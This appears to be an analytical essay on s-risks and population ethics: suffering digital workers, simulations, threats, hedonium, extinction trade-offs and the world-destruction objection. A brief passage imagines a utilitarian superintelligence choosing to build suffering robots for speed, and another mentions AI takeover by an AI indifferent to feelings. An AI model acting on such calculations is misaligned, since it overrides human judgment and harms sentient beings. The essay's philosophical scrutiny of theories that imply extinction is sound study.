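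A future can contain an s-risk and still be wonderful for nearly everyone in it. On Sotala and Gloor's definition, the suffering only has to be severe and vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, which is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

### Digital workers

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if there are vast numbers of digital beings, they will greatly outnumber biological ones. People might own digital beings and do what they like with them, as they do with software today. This would produce vast suffering only if computers can feel, the cheapest way of getting work done involves bad feelings, and the owners either don't notice or care too little to pay for a better design.

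Sotala and Gloor give two reasons why the most efficient worker might suffer. The first is that pain is widespread among animals, so it may be the simplest way to steer behaviour. The second draws on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage people to play and explore, which builds resources such as skills and friendships. An AI that needed its workers to react quickly, but not to gain resources of their own, might give them only negative emotions.

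Both reasons are based on animals that evolved, and engineers have options that evolution lacked. A thermostat prevents high temperatures without, as far as anyone can tell, suffering from them. The economist Robin Hanson expects that in an economy of emulated human brains, the emulations would work most of the time and be generally happy. But Sotala and Gloor point out that this expectation depends on happy workers also being the most productive.

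A benevolent AI could cause this kind of suffering too. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost with each second of delay in settling space. If designing painless robots took one extra day, about 9 × 10¹⁸ potential lives would be lost. At k = 1, the AI would prefer to start at once with robots that suffer, unless their suffering outweighed the loss of those lives.

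Digital workers might do most of the work in the economy, so they could take up a very large share of resources. The forum post *Digital Minds* notes that a digital mind might also fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. But the owners would gain nothing from the suffering itself. If a kinder design cost only slightly more, a minority who cared could pay for it, which is an example of moral trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

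### Simulations and games

An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how often intelligent life appears, and so repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering. A thousand such simulations would clearly meet their definition of an s-risk.

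The main condition for suffering in research simulations is that they are detailed enough to have feelings. Researchers may be able to answer many scientific questions just as well with models too coarse to feel anything. Research simulations would also probably use a small share of a large civilisation's resources, because there is little reason to repeat an experiment once its result is clear.

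Games don't have that limit, since people play them repeatedly for pleasure. Sotala and Gloor imagine vast fantasy wars full of sentient characters who exist only for players to hurt, and note that a player of today's games may kill thousands of opponents. Suppose someone kills a thousand opponents a day, each of whom is conscious only for a painful last minute. That adds up to nearly 17 hours of suffering a day, more than the time the player spends awake. If most citizens played, suffering could make up about half of all experience in a society whose members considered it peaceful. Game designers would need a reason to make the characters conscious, though, since unconscious characters that convincingly imitated pain would probably sell just as well.

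### Cruelty by a few

Some people want others to suffer. Sotala and Gloor mention mass killers who fantasised about torture, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which imprisoned and tortured defectors. Advanced technology could remove some of the present limits on how much suffering such people can cause, because their victims could be healed, copied or kept alive indefinitely.

Suppose one citizen in a million is a committed sadist, everyone controls an equal share of resources, and the sadists spend all of theirs on torment. Then one millionth of all resources goes to causing suffering. If a thousand people owned everything and one of them was a sadist, the share would be one thousandth. Forethought worries that whoever is quickest to claim resources in space might end up with most of them, and nothing ensures that those people would be kind. Cruelty could continue only if the rest of society was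 also unable to see what owners do with their computers, or unwilling to stop them.

The share could be much higher if ordinary people approved of the suffering. Many people already think that criminals should suffer severely, and a society that held this view could punish them for thousands of years.

### Wild animals on new planets

Settlers might create wild ecosystems on other planets because they find nature beautiful or think life should spread. This would be bad only if the animals' lives contained more suffering than happiness. That is plausible for species whose young mostly die soon after birth, but hard to establish.

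Even so, wildlife could use only a tiny share of a star's energy. The Earth intercepts roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and animals use very little of that. Suppose every star had one wild planet like ours, the rest of its light supported happy digital minds, and pain and pleasure took equal energy. Under subtraction, the animals' suffering would then reduce the total by less than a thousandth, even at k = 1,000,000. But under separate aggregation with a limit so low that one star system's worth of suffering can spoil a full universe, 10²² wild planets could still remove nearly all the value.

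### What agents aim at

The main reason to expect more good than bad in the future is that people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things, such as misery, as final goals. MacAskill makes this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Sotala and Gloor discuss an earlier version of it. Almost everyone wants their own life to go well, and many want the same for others.

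Factory farming shows how suffering can become vast even though hardly anyone wants it. Sotala and Gloor cite the writer Ben West's hopeful view that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, the same desire for efficiency that led to factory farming would end most of the suffering. The amount of by-product suffering therefore depends largely on relative costs, and nobody yet knows whether the cheapest digital workers will be contented.

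The argument from aims also assumes that people, or AIs that share their values, stay in control. An AI indifferent to anyone's feelings would create happiness and suffering only by accident. Althaus and Gloor accept that it could create happiness this way. But they argue that human ideas of what is valuable are complex and hard to satisfy by chance, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as highly valuable than would count as severe suffering. This is more convincing for people who value whole lives with knowledge and relationships than for hedonists, who would count a brief, isolated pleasure as good.

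Althaus and Gloor add that astronomical suffering could come about in many ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one. But these routes are far from independent, since most of them require that computers can host suffering. If computers can't, the worst forms of all those routes are ruled out.

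### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same energy

The case for optimism would be much stronger if deliberately created happiness turned out to be far greater per unit of energy than accidental suffering. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagined computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called "hedonium", and its equivalent for pain, "dolorium". He thought that if a civilisation devoted a substantial part of its resources to either, the feelings of ordinary humans and animals would hardly affect the total.

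Suppose hedonium produces a thousand times as much pleasure per joule as the digital workers' lives produce suffering. A civilisation that spends 1% of its energy on hedonium and 99% on miserable workers then has 10 units of happiness for every 0.99 of suffering. This is much better than nothing at k = 1, and stays better than nothing until k passes about 10. Shulman thinks even fairly weak benevolence could make the total positive.

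That conclusion assumes hedonium isn't cancelled by a similar amount of dolorium. If a share h of resources goes to hedonium and a share d to dolorium, then

V = h × H − k × d × D

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D the pain that dolorium yields. Shulman's default expectation was that H = D, by symmetry. Human pain may be capable of greater intensity than human pleasure, but he explained this by evolution. A deadly injury costs an animal far more reproductive success than one act of mating gains it, whereas an engineer could set either feeling to its maximum.

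In the comments, a reader called Gwern objected that horrific pain is easy to cause, while pleasure seems hard to induce, and that well-functioning states are generally rarer than broken ones. Shulman replied that evolution had tied pain to damage because damage is easy to detect in one place, and that artificial minds need not have the same link. This is a good answer to arguments from animal biology, which are a common reason for thinking H and D unequal, but it doesn't show that they are equal.

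Knutsson (2017) questioned whether the comparison means anything without defined units of pleasure and pain. He compared it with asking whether a joule produces more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride. He also noted that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to create than hardware for pleasure, even if both were equally efficient once built. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises another doubt. If people are mostly motivated to satisfy needs and remove discomfort, there may be no pleasures beyond complete contentment, and so nothing for hedonium to maximise.

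In the formula, k and D appear only as a product, so believing that pain takes a tenth as many resources to produce affects choices about resources in the same way as raising k from 1 to 10.

### Threats that someone carries out

The argument from aims is weakest for threats, since someone who makes a threat may deliberately cause suffering because other people want to prevent it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there.

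For a threat to cause suffering, the target has to refuse, perhaps to discourage future threats. The other side must then carry out the threat, perhaps because it has bound itself in advance, and there must be no authority able to prevent this. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people trade but might also help them commit to threats. Forethought is unsure whether groups with different values would agree on a stable legal system that reliably prevented threats.

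A reader of Shulman's post, writing as Hedonic Treader, argued that threats of extreme suffering work only against powerful groups that care about suffering. Futures in which someone is willing to build a lot of hedonium may therefore also be the ones in which someone else has a reason to build dolorium, so benevolence could increase the amount of both.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of a civilisation's resources might go to carrying out threats. Someone who wanted to frighten others cheaply would choose whatever caused the most suffering for the cost, so even a small share might matter far more than the same share spent on careless treatment of workers. With H = D and the rest of a civilisation's resources producing happiness at the same efficiency, a 1% share for threats gives

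0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 at k = 1, and 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at k = 100.

*Convergence and Compromise* considers threats because its case for optimism relies on trade. Even if few people hold the correct moral view, those few might get most of what they value by bargaining with everyone else. Someone who wants a happy society in the Milky Way, for instance, could let total utilitarians have all the other galaxies. The table gives Forethought's conclusions about how such a compromise would turn out if a small but meaningful share of resources went to carrying out threats.

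| Correct moral view | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Limited value, joint aggregation, bads weigh little more than goods | Mostly-great future likely |
| Limited value, joint aggregation, bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |
| Limited value, separate aggregation, floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | At most about as good as extinction |
| Limited value of goods, separate aggregation, no floor on bads | Probably worse than extinction |
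| Unlimited value, bads weigh little more than goods | Uncertain |
| Unlimited value, bads weigh heavily | Mostly-great future unlikely |

Threats do the most damage where bads weigh so heavily that a small quantity can cancel out the goods, or where separate aggregation stops extra happiness from making up for them. On the unlimited view, if bads weigh little, threats are a smaller problem than the difficulty of getting other people to devote enough resources to exactly the right goods.

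Forethought thinks that if threats could be prevented, compromise would probably achieve a mostly-great future on all views except those without an upper limit. It therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. Extortion could do serious damage even if nobody ever carried out a threat, because people who give in lose resources and those with the correct values may be less willing to make threats.

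### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people for forecasts in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for wellbeing.

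The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. When told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median respondent forecast that digital minds would collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation.

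Fifty-two people predicted whether the total welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one was created. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20% of respondents expected a negative total. Optimists thought developers might design minds to be happy, happy minds might work or sell better, and digital minds might be able to change their own bad states. Pessimists mentioned neglect, a lack of legal protection, monotonous work, and suffering during training. The median respondent expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment, but some thought most of the minds' intense feelings could occur during training.

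These answers don't provide the number that the valuation rules need. A rating of 5 is compatible with one mind in ten suffering, or one in a million. Whether a total counts as positive depends on the exchange rate, so two respondents with the same forecast could give opposite answers. Ten years is also much shorter than the futures that s-risk researchers consider.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They point to a larger survey by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the US public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 50% likely. This agreement may only mean that both groups were guessing.

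There is much less evidence about existing systems. In their 2025 report, Caviola and Saad wrote that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had assessed the welfare of its AI, published the results in a model's documentation, and started a research programme on AI welfare. To their knowledge, no other leading developer had publicly acknowledged that digital minds might emerge from current methods. Such assessments can record a system's statements about itself and which tasks it avoids, but they can't yet settle whether it feels anything. There is no agreed test for experience in a machine, and a system trained on human writing could describe distress fluently whether or not it felt any.

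Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a minority of AI systems to be persistently wrong in what they say about their own consciousness. With billions of systems, even a small minority could include many that deny real suffering and many that report suffering they don't feel. Respondents also broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can feel, which would make neglect more likely.

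### One digital mind in a million

Suppose a future civilisation consists almost entirely of digital minds. Out of every million, 999,999 have wonderful lives and one suffers as intensely as the others are happy. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If so, 10¹⁹ minds would be suffering around that star alone, which is more than a billion for every person alive today.

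The table gives the civilisation's value under several rules, where 1 is the value of a civilisation of the same size without suffering. The multiplier is the share-based one that reduced the flourishing civilisation from 100 to 13.5. For separate aggregation, the curve reaches halfway to its limit at one star system. The result depends heavily on size, so the table includes two sizes. The outer columns show the values if the forecast is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

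| Rule | One in a billion suffers | One in a million suffers | One in a thousand suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, k = 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.999998 | 0.998 |
| Subtraction, k = 1,000,000 | 0.999 | −0.000001 | −999 |
| Multiplier on share | 0.99999998 | 0.99998 | 0.977 |
| Separate, a million star systems | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Separate, 10²² star systems | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁹ |

At k = 1, the civilisation is close to perfect, and it would still be if a thousand times as many minds suffered. Someone who holds this view hardly needs a forecast of how many minds will suffer, as long as suffering stays rare. At k = 1,000,000, the judgement of whether the civilisation is good or bad depends on that forecast. The civilisation's value would be 0.9 if one mind in ten million suffered and −9 if one in a hundred thousand did, and no existing forecasting method could tell those two futures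 apart.

The multiplier reduces value only slightly here because it depends on the share of suffering, which is tiny. The constant in its formula would have to be about 690,000 instead of 22 to halve the civilisation's value. Under separate aggregation, a civilisation of a million star systems loses half its value because it contains one star system's worth of suffering. A civilisation that fills the reachable universe has the same proportion of happy minds, but its value is almost exactly the same as that of extinction.

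Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately estimated the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one, about the same as in this civilisation. They thought this was far too high because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen sources of suffering. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that the future will look like this civilisation, but allows a 0.1% chance of an equally large one in which half the minds suffer. The expected share of suffering rises to about one in 2,000. At k = 1, the expected value is still 0.999, but at k = 1,000,000 it is about −500, nearly all of it from the 0.1% scenario.

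## What each rule implies for survival, extinction and risky choices

If a future has an expected value of −500, extinction would be better, and work to help humanity survive into that future would do harm. The S × F model, which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, multiplies the chance of survival by the expected value of the future if we survive. If F is −0.1, then

0.8 × −0.1 = −0.08, but 0.9 × −0.1 = −0.09,

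so raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% makes the future worse in expectation. Raising F still helps. At an 80% chance of survival, moving F from −0.1 to 0 adds 0.08.

The model counts a future full of suffering as survival. Only futures whose value is within 0.001 of zero count as failures to survive, so s-risks lower F but don't change S. With F at 0.1, removing all risk to survival would add 0.02 and perfecting the future would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. With F at −0.1, removing the risk would subtract 0.02, while perfecting the future would add 0.88.

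Whether F can be negative at all depends on the rule. Suppose that survival leads to the flourishing civilisation nine times in ten, and otherwise to its mirror image, with 10 units of good and 100 of suffering. Under subtraction, the expected total is

0.9 × (100 − 10k) + 0.1 × (10 − 100k) = 91 − 19k,

which is negative once k exceeds about 4.8. Since a pure multiplier and a product of scores between 0 and 1 never give a negative value, someone who uses either can never prefer extinction to survival, and has ruled that out before looking at any evidence about suffering.

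### Which worlds need saving

Even if F is positive on average, it could be negative in the worlds where a catastrophe would happen unless we prevented it. MacAskill and Trammell suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 0.19 and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 0.01 and a 38% risk. If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, the chance that our world is badly run rises to 95%. The expected value of the future we saved is then 0.019, about a fifth of the 0.10 expected beforehand.

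In a footnote, they add that this figure could even be negative on some moral views, because a world at high risk of catastrophe may also be at high risk of threats or astronomical suffering. A small change to their numbers is enough. If F is 0.22 in the well-run world and −0.02 in the badly run one, the future as a whole still has an expected value of about 0.10. But the average future that we would save by preventing a catastrophe is worth

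0.05 × 0.22 + 0.95 × −0.02 = −0.008.

MacAskill and Trammell also give an argument in the other direction. If a given amount of computing power can achieve much more than we think, AI takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same hardware. They find the first argument stronger, though they call this debatable. In either case, the sign of F for the whole future doesn't determine whether a particular effort to prevent extinction does good.

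### A ceiling without a floor

Views that limit how good a future can be, but not how bad, tend to favour extinction. Let the best feasible future be worth 1 and the worst −L. If survival brings the worst future with probability p and the best otherwise, extinction is better whenever

p > 1/(1 + L).

L grows as a civilisation's reach grows, but the value of the best future stays close to the ceiling. If L is 1, extinction is better only when the risk exceeds 50%, but a risk of 0.1% is enough if L is 1,000. On a linear view, the values of the best and worst futures scale together, so the threshold is the same in a larger universe.

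Adding a floor removes this bias but permits terrible gambles in worlds already near the floor. MacAskill and finm therefore argue that every view with a meaningful ceiling either permits such gambles or strongly favours extinction.

A person whose valuation has a ceiling but no floor need not prefer extinction. Their bias towards it comes from how far a civilisation could spread, so they might prefer one that stays around a single star. If extinction is worth 0, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, and confinement keeps the worst outcome at −1, survival beats extinction as long as the risk of that outcome is below 44%. But confinement would have to be extremely reliable. If the worst outcome after a breakout is −10,000, a 1 in 12,500 chance of it cancels the whole 0.8.

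Forethought notes that these views might also not favour extinction if aliens would settle our part of the cosmos after humans died out and would be even more likely than humans to produce a very bad future. MacAskill and Trammell guess that there is about an even chance that aliens would settle it in our absence. They also think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if only humans died out.

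Suppose the worst future is worth −10,000, the best is worth 1, and an empty one is worth 0. If humanity survives, it has a 0.1% chance of producing the worst future and otherwise produces the best, so survival is worth about −9. If we die out, there is a 50% chance that aliens arrive, and they have a 1% chance of producing the worst future and otherwise produce the best. Extinction is then worth about −50, so survival is much better. But if the aliens are only as dangerous as we are, extinction is worth about −4.5, which is better than survival. With a 50% chance of aliens arriving, they have to be roughly twice as dangerous as we are for survival to be better.

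This exception works if the view evaluates whatever happens in our region, but not if it applies its ceiling to the difference humanity makes, as some views in Forethought's essay do. Preventing an alien dystopia would make an enormous positive difference, but the ceiling would limit its value to 1, while a dystopia of our own making would usually count in full. On the figures above, survival would still have a value of around −9, compared with 0 for extinction.

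### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it could require someone to cause human extinction deliberately. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If people live on, some of them will certainly suffer, so a ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would have to use the weapon. The philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar objection to his own theory, in Swedish, three years earlier.

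Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering, has equally bad implications. It too requires killing everyone if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. It also requires killing everyone to replace them with happier beings, even if the people killed live in a paradise and their replacements would be only slightly better off.

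The table applies both theories to an agent who can either kill everyone painlessly or do nothing.

| Result of the killing | Traditional utilitarianism | Negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation with 100 good and 10 suffering ends | Forbidden | Required |
| A civilisation with 10 good and 100 suffering ends | Required | Required |
| 1,000 good and 100 suffering replace 100 good and 10 suffering | Required | Forbidden |
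| 101 good replace 100 good, no suffering in either | Required | Optional |

Other rules can also favour shrinking or ending the flourishing civilisation. With the multiplier on the amount of suffering, painlessly removing half of the civilisation would raise its value from 13.5 to 18.4. Subtraction at k = 20 would require ending it altogether.

Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional theory's implications more objectionable. He argues that killing to prevent harm is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet ends an injured animal's suffering or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, and that killing to create extra happiness has no such precedent. But the vet kills the animal for its own sake, and the officer kills an attacker. Most of the ruler's victims would be neither attackers nor better off dead, at least if ordinary lives can be good. Knutsson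 denies that positive wellbeing exists, and his comparison will persuade few people who disagree with him about that.

His more modest conclusion, that the objection gives no reason to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism, is well supported. Anyone who finds mass killing intolerable as an implication of one theory should find it intolerable as an implication of the other, though both theories could still be false.

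### Replies that apply to both theories

Utilitarians of either kind can say that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson points out that both have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who hold other values, partly because cooperation makes them more likely to achieve their most important aims. Human extinction would also leave wild animals suffering with nobody to help them, and a later civilisation, on Earth or elsewhere, might treat its victims worse than we would. These are good reasons to reject any real plan to kill everyone, but they don't answer Smart's example, because a ruler with a perfect weapon needs nobody's cooperation.

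Some utilitarians reply that people do the most good by following ordinary moral rules and developing decent characters, which would keep them from calculating whether to commit mass murder. Knutsson rejects this as a defence of either theory because each would still imply that the killing was right in some cases, and it might be best for at least a few powerful people to be prepared to do it.

A more direct answer is to separate how good an outcome is from what a person may do to bring it about. MacAskill does this for all of *Better Futures*, where he says he doesn't claim that people should maximise the good whatever the means. Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, describes philosophers who combine negative utilitarianism with human rights, which limit what may be done to improve the world. Others change the theory of value. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) replaces minimising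 suffering with a theory based on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

A limit on permissible acts would forbid Smart's ruler from using the weapon, since that would violate everyone's rights. It gives much less guidance to a government deciding how much to spend on deflecting asteroids, because spending the money on something else violates nobody's right not to be killed. Obligations to people alive today would usually favour the asteroid programme, as MacAskill says of special obligations in general. But how much more to spend for the sake of future generations depends on whether F is positive, and so on the rule for counting suffering.

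### A safe option and a gamble

Someone unsure which rule is correct could average the verdicts of several. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill use two options to illustrate the difficulty.

- The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia (a near-best future), a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

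The evaluation uses three views, each given a one-third chance of being correct. The first has no limits on value, the second has limits above and below, and the third has a limit above only. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third. The figures below assume that eutopia means the best feasible future and dystopia means the worst.

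| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit above only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Simple average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

The simple average favours safety by a wide margin and ranks the upside-focused option far below extinction. Both results come almost entirely from one view's figure of −10,000 for dystopia. But each view's numbers are meaningful only relative to that view's other numbers. Multiplying all of the unlimited view's numbers by any factor above about 1,800 would give the upside-focused option the highest average, without changing any choice that the view's followers make.

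To average the views, one therefore has to decide which differences in value they agree about. The simple average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption because it makes the views' weights depend on the size of the universe we can affect. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that this universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using the simple average to choose between options of a fixed size would then have had to cut the unlimited view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

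A second method fixes a probability distribution over possible outcomes and treats one standard deviation in value as equally important on every view, so that no view has higher stakes in general than another. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that this makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

That result isn't robust, because the standard deviations depend heavily on the probability assigned to dystopia. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the standard deviations are about 0.71, 0.79 and 4,330. Dividing by them shrinks the −999.3 to −0.23, and the upside-focused option comes out ahead. If dystopia has a probability of one in a thousand and the other three outcomes are equally likely, the last standard deviation is about 316, and the safety-focused option comes out well ahead.

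The third method compares the views in pairs. The unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit both count bads linearly, so it is plausible that they agree on how bad a dystopia is. To make them agree, we have to multiply the unlimited view's numbers by 10,000, which puts its best future at 10,000 and its worst at −10,000. The two limited views plausibly agree on the distance from zero to the upper limit, so their numbers stay as they are. The averages are then

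(501 + 0.77 + 0.77) / 3 = 167 for safety, and (6,000 + 0.6 − 999.3) / 3 = 1,667 for upside.

This matches Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdict that the pairwise method makes the upside-focused option far more attractive. They don't draw strong conclusions, but they think the unlimited view should have more influence than the simple average gives it, at least when comparing options that are all better than extinction. They also mention the reply that a follower of the unlimited view who didn't know what the world was like would want the most say in worlds where people could create vastly more value than in ours, and so might deserve little say here.

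So uncertainty about morality is at best a partial answer to Smart's objection. On the simple average, a one-third chance that value has a ceiling but no floor is enough to make extinction better than the upside-focused option, but the pairwise method makes that option much better than extinction under the same uncertainty.

The pairwise verdict also depends on the unlimited view giving goods and bads equal weight. If the worst feasible future is as large as the best and bads count k times as much as goods, the upside-focused option is worth 0.7 − 0.1k on that view, which is less than the safe option's 0.05 when k is above 6.5. MacAskill's overall estimate of the extra weight for bads runs from 4 to 10, so someone who applied it directly to a linear view would choose the upside-focused option at the low end of his range and the safe option at the high end.

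### Where removing suffering gains most

The rules also differ on where to focus efforts to reduce suffering. The table shows the gain under each rule from removing 10 units of suffering in each of three worlds. The rules use different units, so gains can be compared only within a row. The last two rules use the curve x/(1 + |x|).

| Rule | 100 good, 10 suffering | 1 good, 10 suffering | 100 good, 100 suffering |
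|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 10k | 10k | 10k |
| Multiplier on amount | 86.5 | 0.86 | 0.000001 |
| Mixed, amount, k = 1 | 96.5 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Joint aggregation | 0.001 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| Separate aggregation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

Under subtraction, a person who wants to reduce suffering should work wherever it is easiest to prevent. Under the multiplier, she should work where people are already happiest, because preventing suffering there is worth a hundred times as much as in the world with one unit of good. In that poorer world, suffering outweighs happiness ten to one. Yet the multiplier strangely implies that people there would do better to ignore the suffering and create 10 more units of good, which would add 1.35 to the world's value.

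Separate aggregation ranks the first two worlds equally, while joint aggregation ranks the second higher because removing the suffering there changes the balance from bad to good.

### Fixing one factor among many

Carl Shulman objected, in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, that if a future's value is a product of many factors, improving one of them may achieve very little. When the product is very fragile, there is plenty of room for improvement, but people will still get many factors wrong after any intervention. Raising the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum multiplies its value by ten but adds almost nothing in absolute terms. Shulman thought far more was at stake in worlds that would otherwise get things systematically right, where an intervention might prevent a disruption such as a permanent and capricious dictatorship.

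MacAskill answered that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but may not be if there are five. In the toy model with independent, uniform scores, perfecting one of five factors raises the expected product from 1/32 to 1/16, a gain of about 0.03. Perfecting one of a hundred also doubles the expected product, but the gain is only about 8 × 10⁻³¹. MacAskill suggested that the best opportunities may lie where value is a product of only a few factors. One could also aim to make a difference in worlds that already have every factor right except one, or improve all the factors together.

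Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value without improving any factor's average score. For a hundred perfectly correlated uniform scores, the expected product is 1/101, or about 0.01, compared with 8 × 10⁻³¹ if they are independent. Better collective decision-making might have this effect, since a society that reasons well about one moral question is likely to reason well about others.

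MacAskill agreed with Shulman about worlds where people converge on the right values, but disagreed about worlds where a great future is easy to reach only because the correct moral view has a low ceiling. Calling these low-ceiling worlds more important assumes, as the simple average does, that reaching 100% matters equally on every view.

Shulman's objection applies to suffering only if suffering is one of the factors. If a rule subtracts suffering separately from the product, as the mixed rule does, then removing 10 units of it gains at least 10k, no matter how many other things have gone wrong. In a world that will waste nearly all its potential anyway, preventing suffering may be one of the few ways to make a large difference.
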